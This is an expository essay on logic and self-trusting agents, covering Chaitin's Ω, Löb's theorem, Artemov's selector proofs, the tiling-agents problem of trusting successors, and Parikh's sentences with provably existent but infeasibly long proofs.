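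Let r be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, whose complexity C(r) is at least n. Adding the single axiom "C(r) ≥ n" to PA lets it prove every true Π₁ statement with a complexity of up to n minus a constant. The complexity of a Π₁ statement here is roughly the length of the shortest program whose failure to halt is equivalent to the statement.

The axiom works because it provides a time limit for the halting problem. Every n-bit string before r has a program shorter than n bits, so one can run all the programs shorter than n bits until they have printed all of these strings. Suppose this takes B steps. Then any program a little shorter than n bits that is still running after B steps will run forever. If it halted later, one could find r by running all the programs shorter than n bits for as many steps as it took to halt, and taking the first n-bit string that none of them had printed.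 This procedure would describe r in fewer than n bits, which the axiom rules out.

With a typical incompressible string, the search never ends, because many of the strings before it are also incompressible and no short program prints them. Bienvenu and colleagues show that such strings can contribute little to what PA proves. If PA cannot prove a statement φ, one can choose at least 1,023 of every 1,024 strings x of each length n above ten and add the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 10" for every chosen string, so that PA with all these infinitely many axioms still doesn't prove φ.

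Even for the special strings, the bounds have to be accurate. If we weaken each axiom from "C(r) ≥ n" to "C(r) ≥ n − c log n", for a suitable constant c, PA with the axioms for all n no longer proves every true Π₁ statement. At n = 20,000, log n is only about 14. But PA can again prove every true Π₁ statement if we add, for every string, a lower bound that is at least half the string's true complexity.

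Chaitin's halting probability, written Ω, contains the same kind of information in a single infinite sequence of bits. Take a programming language in which every program marks its own end, and toss a coin to write a program one bit at a time. Ω is the probability that this produces a program that halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that halt,

where |q| is the length of q in bits. The value of Ω depends on the language, but its useful properties do not.

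Suppose that Ω begins 0.101 in binary, so that it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. An agent runs all programs in parallel and, whenever a program q halts, adds 2^(−|q|) to a running total. The total eventually reaches 5/8. Any program of three bits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and take the total to at least 6/8, which is more than Ω. In the same way, the first n bits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. With somewhat over 20,000 bits of Ω and unlimited time, an agent could find out whether the 745-state machine described earlier ever halts, and hence whether ZFC is consistent.

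The running total approaches Ω from below, but no program can determine in general when the first n bits have stopped changing. T can determine only finitely many bits of Ω. These bits are also nearly as incompressible as coin tosses, so an agent that stored 20,000 tosses would be about as complex as one that stored 20,000 bits of Ω, but the tosses would not help determine which programs halt.

### Can observation make an agent better at mathematics?

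An agent with sensors can take in far more bits than it started with, and some people have thought it must do so to improve. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses a version of this argument against self-improving machines. A closed system, with no input and no true randomness, cannot increase its complexity, and a solver that settles the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size must have a complexity of about that size. So, the argument goes, a machine can become better at mathematics only by taking in outside data.

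The claim about closed systems needs a small correction, because the state of a closed system at an arbitrary step t can be more complex than its program by about log₂ t. For example, a very short program that lists all strings will eventually print strings of any complexity. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about space when he says that the Earth alone is more complex than the whole universe, whose laws might fit into 500 bits, because one also has to specify where in the universe the Earth is. The correction isn't needed for his example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, stops after a set number of generations and prints the winner. That program specifies when to stop, so the winner is no more complex than the program, give or take a constant. For an arbitrary step, the correction is only a few hundred bits in any feasible run, so it doesn't affect his argument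 much.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that even if a good solver has to be complex, making a solver more complex doesn't have to make it better. An agent that stores a large number of random bits becomes much more complex without learning to solve anything. Bienvenu and colleagues' conservation theorem later made this precise for axioms that a reasoner draws at random. Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that generates a universe in which a vast civilisation develops over trillions of years. The civilisation as a whole has a complexity of about 400 bits, far less than that of the human who wrote the program, but it is surely better at mathematics.

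He then considers what kind of observation could help, such as a light in the sky that flashes on and off to show which programs halt. The answers might all be correct, but the agent could not tell this by looking at it, so it would have to trust the light from the start. Readers of the essay pointed out that such a light would be easier to check than this suggests. The agent could ask about a program that searches for a proof of φ and halts only if the first proof it finds has a 1 in a given position. It could ask about each position in turn to recover the whole proof, then check it. It would need to trust the light only where no proof exists, which includes the cases that would take it beyond T. No such light could appear in a world that a computer could simulate, because the simulation would solve the halting problem.

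A bounded reasoner that sees a brilliant proof written in the sky may gain more from it than from anything it could work out alone, because checking a proof can be quick even when finding it is hopeless. This is true even if the proof contains no information that was not already implicit in the axioms. Yudkowsky points out that a closed system with unlimited memory could find the same proof by writing out every possible sensory experience, along with its own reaction to each. That is correct but of little use to a bounded reasoner, because if the proof is 20,000 bits long, there are 2^20,000 strings to go through.

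A similar dispute took place in the comments on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. One commenter observed that an agent can't find out how a secret coin toss landed by building a more intelligent successor. But an agent that knows the axioms of mathematics has not thereby proved every theorem, so it can still make many inferences without new data. Another comment dismissed the question of whether a successor could be more complex than the agent that wrote it. It said the answer was obviously no if the agent had not yet observed anything, and that a more interesting question was which axioms the two systems would use to reason about the world. The step-number bound again allows the successor to be slightly more complex, but the comment seems right about which question matters.

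Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be astonished if some 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Readers replied that one exists. Of the 50-state machines that halt, one runs the longest. A known result implies that some machine with fewer than 156 states prints a number at least as large as that running time. This leaves over 340 states for a simulator that runs any given 50-state machine for that many steps and reports whether it has stopped. However, no reliable method will find such a solver in general, and someone who came across one by luck could not be sure that it was a solver.

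The distinction between a solver that exists and one that an agent can find also matters for *A quick sketch on how the Curry-Howard isomorphism kinda*..., a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that borrows Chaitin's metaphor of weight and measures programs and data in kilograms. More weight means being able to settle whether more programs halt. The post describes an agent that starts as a 10-kilogram program and learns 10 kilograms of facts about the world. With 20 kilograms, it can prove theorems about a 12-kilogram successor and decide to trust it. It then hands over its data and restarts as the heavier agent, which still has 8 kilograms of data to learn from.

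A commenter objected that the restart was pointless because, if the original agent could already prove reliable things about the 12-kilogram agent, it was already the more powerful of the two. The author answered that the heavier agent would compress data better and so learn faster from the same amount of it. That may be a good reason to build the heavier agent, but the weights of the two agents don't establish that it would learn faster.

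Another commenter argued that it was trivial that some machine could solve the halting problem for all programs up to a given size. There are only finitely many such programs, so some machine contains a table of the right answers. But nobody has a general way to find the right table. The author replied that an agent could learn its way up a hierarchy of theories, by adding the axiom that its theory is consistent, then the axiom that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. When the commenter asked how the agent would do this, the author admitted that this was "the tough bit".

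A table is also a very inefficient way to store the answers. For programs of up to n bits, it needs roughly 2^n entries, whereas the first n bits of Ω contain the same information. One participant therefore suggested measuring the author's kilograms in bits of Ω, and then explained why an agent shouldn't expect to gain more of these bits from experience. Seeing a program halt gives the agent a lower bound on Ω. To determine the next bit, the agent also needs an upper bound, which requires knowing that certain programs will never halt. It can't learn that by watching them for any finite time.

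A computable world couldn't keep supplying the answers either. Suppose some process in it eventually listed all and only the programs that never halt. We could then decide whether any program halts by running it while simulating the process, and waiting until either the program stopped or the process listed it. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The agent might have some bits of Ω built in, but it couldn't go on acquiring correct ones forever. Guessing doesn't help much. An agent that tosses a coin for each of the next 30 bits has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting them all right. The running total never reaches a guess that is too high, and although it eventually passes one that is too low, there is no limit on how long that may take.

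The kilogram post's author replied that an agent could reason inductively, as people do. If a program has run for a very long time and seems to be stuck in an endless pattern, the agent has good reason to believe that it won't halt, and a theory that has produced no contradiction so far becomes more credible. Yudkowsky similarly explains that people come to trust PA by reasoning that it has never produced a contradiction and so probably never will. But a commenter on the post pointed out that, for most of their run, the longest-running machines that halt also look as though they will go on forever. Small programs that nobody designed to be difficult can be hard to predict too. According to the Collatz conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 eventually leads from any positive integer to 1, but nobody has proved this.

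## Can an agent know that it has proved something, and trust the result?

Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons in PA therefore can't prove in PA that PA is trustworthy, though it has the weaker evidence that PA has never produced a contradiction. The agent can still check a particular proof, prove that the check succeeded, and act on the result. The problem arises when it has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, including those that it or a successor will find later.

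### Proving that a proof exists

Once each formula and each proof has a number, T can express "p is a proof of φ" as a statement about two numbers. The sentence □φ means that some p is a proof of φ.

Suppose an agent has found such a p. Its checker tests whether each line of p is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. This is a finite computation, and T can reproduce any finite computation step by step, much as it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. So T proves "p is a proof of φ", and □φ follows. The extra work is manageable. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then the proof that such a proof exists has a length polynomial in ℓ.

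This gives the first of three derivability conditions, which Hilbert and Bernays formulated in 1939 and Martin Löb later simplified:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D2 holds because anyone with proofs of φ → ψ and φ can write one after the other and add ψ as a last line. An outsider can see that D1 holds for T by thinking about the checker, but D3 requires that this reasoning be carried out within T. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the derivation of D3 for PA at about a dozen tedious pages. With D3, an agent that reasons in T can prove that whenever φ has a proof, "φ has a proof" has one too.

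None of the conditions lets T derive φ from □φ. They would all hold even if □φ meant only "φ is a sentence", which is also true when φ is false.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T can prove a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb's answer, three years later, was yes, and it followed from a more general theorem:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof resembles a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

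T cannot define truth for its own sentences, so it escapes the paradox, but it can define provability. By a standard result called the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S has a proof, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), from 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from 3 by D2.
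5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from 4 by D2.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □φ, from 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □S → φ, from 7 and 8.
10. S, from 1 and 9.
11. □S, from 10 by D1.
12. φ, from 9 and 11.

T can therefore prove reflection for φ, the step from □φ to φ, only when it already proves φ, which makes the step useless. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". The sentence "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so T can prove it only if T also proves 0 = 1.

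The restriction also covers statements nobody has reason to doubt. Most mathematicians would agree that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture. An agent could get the conditional by adding the axiom that PA is consistent. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could confirm this by calculation. PA would then both prove and refute the conjecture, which the axiom rules out. But the agent now reasons in a stronger theory, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory's proofs too. Similarly, Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that someone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that they are consistent, although their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

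### A proof in hand

An agent that has a proof of φ doesn't need □φ → φ, because the proof itself ends with φ. In fact, for every concrete string p, T proves

if p is a proof of φ, then φ.

If the checker accepts p, φ is a theorem, so T also proves the weaker statement that φ holds if p is a proof of it. If the checker rejects p, T can reproduce the check and prove that p is not a proof of φ, and the conditional follows whether or not φ is true. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection. Gödel suggested in 1938 that PA could prove it, and Artemov and Strassen independently showed in 1992 that it can.

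For each string p, T proves that if p is a proof of φ, then φ, but the proofs differ from string to string. The sentence □φ → φ states this for all p at once, and by Löb's theorem T proves that sentence only if φ is already a theorem of T.

A theory can be consistent and still prove, falsely, that a proof exists. Suppose we add to PA the axiom "0 = 1 has a proof in PA". The new theory is consistent because PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA. An agent that reasons in the new theory can prove that a contradiction has a proof, yet for any string it examines, it can also prove that the string is not such a proof. So a theorem of the form □φ, without the proof of φ, is only as trustworthy as the theory that proves it. If T is reliable about computations, an agent that has proved □φ can search for the proof of φ and expect the search to end, though perhaps not soon.

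Suppose an agent deletes a proof to save memory and keeps a note, □_k φ, that φ had a proof of at most k symbols. For any particular k, T proves □_k φ → φ, because either some string of at most k symbols is a proof of φ, or T can confirm that none is. Checking every string is infeasible even for k = 100, but shorter arguments sometimes exist. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, cites 1986 results by Pudlák which imply that PA can prove, with a proof of length polynomial in k, that no PA proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction. A single argument covering every k would amount to □φ → φ again. Löb's theorem also has a bounded form, for statements that depend on k.

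### Can PA vouch for its proofs one at a time?

Artemov believes that this approach goes much further and lets PA prove its own consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he follows Hilbert's idea that a consistency proof consists of a method that takes any derivation and produces a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the method always works. Artemov calls this pair a selector proof, and he gives one for PA that PA can formalise.

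His method takes a derivation and picks a definition of truth that covers all the formulas in it. PA has such a definition for the formulas in any given derivation, though not for all its formulas together. PA then proves that every line is true. Since "0 = 1" is not true, the derivation doesn't end with it. Grobner extends the result to ZF, a standard set theory, and to many stronger theories with a slightly different method. These theories can prove that any given finite list of their own axioms is consistent, so the method extracts the finitely many axioms the derivation uses and applies the consistency proof for that list.

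Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. He considers the usual consistency sentence too strong. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers after all the ordinary ones, and in some of these structures an extra number counts as a proof of 0 = 1. No such number corresponds to a derivation anyone could write down. He also claims that his result removes a perceived barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves.

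Grobner accepts the construction but doesn't think it challenges Gödel's theorem. He also describes a much simpler method that produces the required proofs for any theory with enough arithmetic. The method runs a proof checker on a given string x. If x is not a proof of 0 = 1, the method writes out the computation that shows this. If x is such a proof, the method uses the contradiction to prove any statement, including "x is not a proof of 0 = 1". This works whether or not the theory is consistent, so its success is not evidence of consistency. Artemov's method and Grobner's own method avoid this shortcut by examining what the derivation uses.

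Even so, an agent gains little self-trust from these consistency proofs. PA proves that, for every x, PA has a proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. To conclude that no x is a proof of 0 = 1, the agent must assume that those proofs are right, which is equivalent to assuming that PA is consistent. The agent doesn't need the method to check that a single derivation is not a proof of 0 = 1, since it can read the last line. Artemov replies to a similar worry that the informal argument is the convincing part, and that formalising it only confirms that it needs no principles beyond PA. That seems a fair account of what the formal proof adds, but an agent that doubts PA would have to doubt the informal argument too.

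In *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Gadsby studies the method mainly as a technical tool. He notes a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but also finds infinitely many sound theories stronger than PA whose consistency has a selector proof in PA.

### Making the proof part of the claim

Explicit reflection has a less disputed use in the Logic of Proofs, the first of several "justification logics", which Artemov introduced in 1995. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, by Artemov and Kuznets, sets out its rules. The formula t:F, which replaces □F, means that t is a proof of F. The logic has symbols for building new proofs from old ones. If s proves F → G and t proves F, then s·t proves G. If t proves F, then !t proves that t proves F. The proof s + t proves everything that either s or t proves, and constants stand for the proofs of axioms.

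| Step | Some proof exists | A named proof |
|---|---|---|
| Combining proofs | □(F → G) → (□F → □G) | s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G) |
| Knowing that one has a proof | □F → □□F | t:F → !t:(t:F) |
| Reflection | □F → F only if T proves F | t:F → F for every F |

Replacing every named proof in the theorems of this logic with □ gives exactly the theorems of S4, a standard logic of knowledge. S4 has □F → F as an axiom, so its □ can't mean "has a proof in T". Artemov's theorem lets us instead read each □ in a theorem of S4 as standing for a particular proof.

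Without such a reading, S4 is a poor model of an agent that can form sentences about its own knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S4 and two other standard logics, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent for such agents. All three obey counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, so if self-referential sentences are allowed, the twelve steps above remain valid with "the agent knows" in place of "has a proof". S4 and S5 assert □F → F for every F, and therefore prove every F. KD45 models belief, which can be false, so it asserts only that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is equivalent to □F → F where F is a contradiction, so KD45 proves that contradiction.

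Naming the proof also gives a test for logical omniscience. Artemov and Kuznets count a system as not logically omniscient if there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid claim A of the form "F is known", F has a proof in the system of size at most P(|A|), where |A| is the size of A. A stronger version requires an algorithm that finds the proof in time polynomial in |A|.

The usual logics of knowledge almost certainly fail. The claim □F is only one symbol longer than F, so a system that passed would have a fairly short proof of every valid formula, including those of ordinary true-or-false logic. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short proof. Passing the stronger test would make P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, equal to NP. Most computer scientists don't expect either equality to hold.

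For provability in PA, the failure follows without any unproved assumption. As shown earlier, for any computable function f, some theorems φ of n symbols have no proof shorter than f(n), yet the claim □φ is hardly longer than φ. If the claim instead includes the full proof p, PA passes trivially, because the claim already contains a proof of φ.

Justification logics pass the test in a less trivial way. The term t is a compact record of how the proof goes, and a program can quickly rebuild the proof from it. Because a constant can stand for infinitely many axioms and so hide an unlimited amount of information, Artemov and Kuznets require the claim to list the finitely many axioms it uses. By this standard, someone who claims to know a strategy that never loses at chess has to include enough of the analysis for others to reconstruct it feasibly. The test distinguishes a person who has that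 analysis from one who only knows the rules, but it doesn't help anyone find the analysis.

### Relying on a successor's proofs

An agent can follow the rule of acting on φ after checking a proof of φ without ever proving that its own proofs are trustworthy. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle to following the rule. It becomes one when the agent needs to prove that another agent following the same rule will do well.

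Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this problem in 2013 in their work on "tiling agents". The name compares a property that survives from each agent to its successor with a tile that repeats across a floor. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent B that follows the same rule with the same T. From B's design, A can prove

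if B takes action b, then □(b is safe).

A needs to prove that if B takes b, then b is safe. This requires reflection for "b is safe" (if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe), which T can prove only for actions it already proves safe. So A would have to work out in advance which of B's possible actions are safe, which is the work B was built to avoid. Actions that A can prove dangerous are also a problem. To show that B will never take one, A would have to prove that T does not prove the false statement that the action is safe, and this would establish that T is consistent.

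The argument also applies when B is the agent's own future self. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant observe that, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is another part of the environment. So an agent that requires a proof of safety before every action can't justify leaving itself switched on if its later actions will rest on proofs it hasn't yet found.

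One remedy is to give A a stronger theory than B. If B reasons in T and A reasons in T plus reflection for T, A can prove that B's actions are safe. But B then can't approve a successor that uses T, only one with a weaker theory. An agent that starts with ten layers of reflection can have ten generations of approved successors, each with fewer layers than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

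That paper suggests allowing the successor to think but not to act, making it a theorem-proving assistant. For an agent that rewrites itself, the equivalent might be a limit on which parts of its code it may change. If the assistant also hands over its proofs, A can check each one and needs only explicit reflection. This can save A a lot of work, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. But A has to take every action itself, and can act no faster than it can check.

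A could also limit B to proofs of at most k symbols. For each action b in a finite list, T proves that if "b is safe" has a proof that short, then b is safe. But proving this may take as much searching as B would have done, unless A finds a shortcut like Pudlák's. A would also have to repeat this work for a successor allowed longer proofs.

Dropping one of the derivability conditions would block the twelve-step proof, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two weaker logics for this purpose. But only weakening a condition may not be enough, since *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) derives a form of Löb's theorem from a weakened version of D3.

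Some researchers have stopped requiring proof. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for work on tiling, one participant said they had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory.

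In their simplest model, the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. Some actions rewrite part of the policy. If the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves rewriting, another behaves identically and rewrites nothing, because it contains the new actions from the start. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single choice and has no later decision to trust.

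Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. It knows that its other choices come from the same decision rule, but not what they will be. This meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. But the assumptions are strong. A self-modification may change only one action and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. Its estimate of how well a later choice will turn out must also be at least as high as if it had already worked out the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

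The proof also relies on the agent having sensible expectations about its own expectations, which is itself a difficult problem. Because every assumption concerns what the agent expects, an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy all the assumptions and see no reason to change.

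## What can be known about a theorem whose proof is too long to write or check?

An agent can have good grounds to believe that a theorem has a proof without ever having that proof. For some sentences φ, T has a fairly short proof of □φ, but every proof of φ needs more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. More often, somebody has written the proof out, but it is so long that whoever wrote or checked it has probably made a mistake. In both cases the agent has to decide how much to rely on a theorem whose proof it can't check line by line.

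### Stronger axioms, shorter proofs

As shown earlier, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. In 1936 Gödel made a related claim about changing the axioms. Take a sequence of theories that starts with PA, which is about numbers. The next theory adds sets of numbers, the one after that adds sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that each theory after PA shortens the proofs of some theorems of the previous theory by more than any computable function can bound.

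Gödel never gave a proof, as Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. He also counted lines rather than symbols, and a line count depends heavily on how one writes the axioms. Buss gives an extreme example in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, where the axioms are all sentences of the form "A and k = k", with k the code number of a PA proof of A. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof, and every theorem of PA follows from them in a few lines. These proofs are no shorter in symbols, because k takes at least as many symbols to write as the proof it encodes. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved Gödel's claim for symbols. The first publicly known proof for lines, in the usual notation with plus and times, came in Buss (1994), *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs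 I*.

No computable function bounds how much a new axiom can shorten proofs of PA's theorems, provided PA does not already prove the axiom. Pudlák (1998) gives Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's short argument for this in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let α be a sentence that PA does not prove, such as the statement that PA is consistent. Suppose that some increasing computable function f bounded the saving, so that whenever PA plus α proves a theorem of PA in m symbols, PA alone proves it in at most f(m). A program could then decide whether any given sentence φ follows from PA plus the negation of α. This happens exactly when PA proves "α or φ". With α as an axiom, that sentence has a proof of about two lines, so the program can work out m in advance. If PA proves the sentence at all, it does so within f(m) symbols, so the program can search that far and stop. But PA plus the negation of α is a consistent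 theory with enough arithmetic that no program can decide what follows from it, so no such f exists.

The theorems whose proofs become so much shorter in this argument all have the form "α or φ". Someone who accepts α can prove them almost immediately, while someone who doesn't has to derive φ from the negation of α.

Pudlák finds such results disturbing for anyone who hopes to explain why a problem has resisted solution. Suppose that, after great effort, somebody showed that "P is different from NP" has no proof of feasible length in standard set theory. The statement might still have a short proof in set theory plus the axiom that set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians already believe. So even if a theorem has no feasible proof in T, an agent willing to assume slightly more than T may still be able to prove it.

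### Gödel's question to von Neumann

An agent with a fixed proof budget can in principle find out whether a sentence has a proof within that budget by trying every string. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, a letter of March 1956, Gödel asked how much faster a machine could be. Let t(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, for the worst formula, to determine whether the formula has a proof of n symbols in basic logic. Gödel wrote that t(n) must grow at least in proportion to n, and that it seemed to him entirely possible that it grew no faster than n or n². For n = 10,000 and an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10^16,990 strings to try, whereas n² is a hundred million.

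Gödel thought such a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would choose n large enough that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, regards its question as arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

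Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even for formulas that contain only true-or-false variables. A fast method for this problem would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in NP, so Gödel's quadratic machine can exist only if P equals NP. The result assumes that n is written in unary, as a row of n marks. The input is then at least as long as the proof, so checking a proposed proof takes little time relative to the length of the input. If n were written in decimal, a hundred-digit n could allow proofs too long for anyone to write.

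Buss also confirmed Gödel's claim that no machine can do the job in time that grows more slowly than n, but this is a very weak barrier, hardly more than the time it takes to read a proof. In his 2021 lecture, Buss argues against Gödel's optimism on the grounds that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. He concludes that no feasible method can reliably answer those questions. But his first premise comes from experience, mostly with problems that interested somebody. Gödel's t(n) measures the time needed for the hardest formula of each length, so machines could become very good at the problems people care about while t(n) remained enormous.

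A bounded agent that finds a proof of φ with at most n symbols has shown that one exists. If there is no such proof, there may be no short way to show that, and unless NP equals coNP, for some formulas there isn't one. An agent that has searched for a long time without success usually can't prove that no such proof exists.

### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that a theorem can have no feasible proof although the fact that it is provable has a fairly short one. To see how, let T be PA and let n be 10^100. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write a proof of n symbols. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence P for which T proves

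P ↔ ¬□_n P.

In words, P is equivalent to the statement that P has no proof in T of at most n symbols.

P is true, and therefore has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer. Suppose P were false. Then it would have such a proof, and T could prove □_n P by a line-by-line check of that proof. But □_n P is equivalent to the negation of P, so T would prove both P and its negation, which is impossible because T is consistent.

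T does prove P, however. There are finitely many strings of at most n symbols, about 50 to the power 10^100. None of them is a proof of P, and T can prove this for each string by checking it step by step. Together these results imply ¬□_n P, and P follows.

The proof that P is provable has only a few steps, which T can carry out as follows:

1. □_n P → □P, since a proof of at most n symbols is a proof.
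2. ¬□_n P → □(¬□_n P), since T can reproduce the search through all the strings.
3. □(¬□_n P → P), by D1 from the equivalence that defines P.
4. ¬□_n P → □P, from 2 and 3 by D2.
5. □P, from 1 and 4.

Line 2 takes the most work to formalise, because T has to prove that it can complete any finite search. But T can prove this once, for every n, without carrying out the search. The length of the whole proof depends on n only through the notation for n, and 10^100 has only 101 digits.

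A larger n widens the gap, provided that n still has a short definition. *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (1992) states Parikh's result for every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list. For any primitive recursive function g, there is a theorem P whose shortest proof is longer than g(k), where k is the length of the shortest proof that P is provable. The primitive recursive functions include 2^k, towers of exponents and much faster-growing functions. Buss reports in his survey that Parikh also extended the result to repeated provability ("it is provable that P is provable", and so on).

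### Does the agent know P?

An agent that has only the five-step proof of □P needs one instance of reflection, □P → P, to conclude P. T proves □P → P because it proves P, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. But T has no short proof of □P → P. If it did, the agent could combine that proof with the short proof of □P to get a short proof of P, which doesn't exist. So an agent that accepts only what it has derived in T within its budget will never accept P, even though it can prove that a proof of P exists.

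The agent could adopt a new rule that lets it infer A from a proof of □A. If T proves only true statements about which computations end, the rule adds no theorems, because A has a proof whenever T proves □A. But the rule can shorten proofs enormously. Visser and Zoethout (2018) study provability under this rule as "fast provability" in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*. The consistent theory described earlier does not meet the condition on T, because its extra axiom falsely states that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA. Every PA proof is also a proof in that theory, so the new rule would let the agent infer 0 = 1.

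Adding the axiom "T is consistent" gives a short proof of P from a weaker assumption, because the agent only has to formalise the argument above that P is true. If P had a proof of at most n symbols, T would prove that it had one, and so would prove both P and its negation. The axiom excludes this, so P holds. The length of this proof again depends on n only through the notation for n, while T without the axiom needs more than 10^100 symbols. The assumption is weaker because the theory with the false axiom is consistent but proves false statements about which proofs exist.

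Whether the agent knows P depends on what knowledge requires. Artemov and Kuznets's test for logical omniscience required a claim of knowledge to include enough of the proof for others to feasibly reconstruct it, and by that standard nobody knows P as a theorem of T. But whenever the agent acts on a theorem of T, it relies on T being consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. It would be odd for the agent to rely on T in this way and remain undecided about P. Adding "T is consistent" to T doesn't remove the problem, because the diagonal lemma supplies another such sentence for the stronger theory, with proofs just as far out of reach.

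### Ruling out a short contradiction

The argument for P works under a weaker assumption than the consistency of T. If P had a proof of n symbols, verifying that proof inside T would take n^c symbols for some constant c, and a contradiction would follow within roughly that length. So it is enough to assume that T proves no contradiction in n^c symbols or fewer. Logicians call this a finite consistency statement, and write Con_T(m) when the bound is m symbols.

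Gödel's second theorem shows that T can't prove Con_T(m) for all m at once. Pudlák (1986), in *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements*, asked whether T could at least have a feasible proof for a particular m. He showed, as Harvey Friedman had in 1979, that every proof of Con_T(m) in T has more than m^ε symbols, where ε is a positive number that depends on T. This is because T has a short proof that Con_T(n^c) implies P, so if T could prove Con_T(n^c) in far fewer than n symbols, it could also prove P in fewer than n.

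This lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that a single proof of Con_T(m) for all m would yield a proof of each particular Con_T(m) in about as many symbols as m has digits, which is fewer than the lower bound allows when m is large.

Pudlák's upper bound for PA, a fixed power of m, also holds for set theory and for many theories with finitely many axioms. Like Artemov's method, the proof uses a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity. With it, T proves that every line is true in proofs of at most 1 symbol, then in proofs of at most 2 symbols, and so on up to m. For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later reduced the upper bound to a constant times m. In a version of logic that lets a proof name any object it has shown to exist, he raised the lower bound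 to a constant times m/(log m)². When m is 10^100, this is about 10^95 times the constant. The same methods give a proof of P whose length is a fixed power of n, which is far shorter than the search through every string but still far too long for any agent to write.

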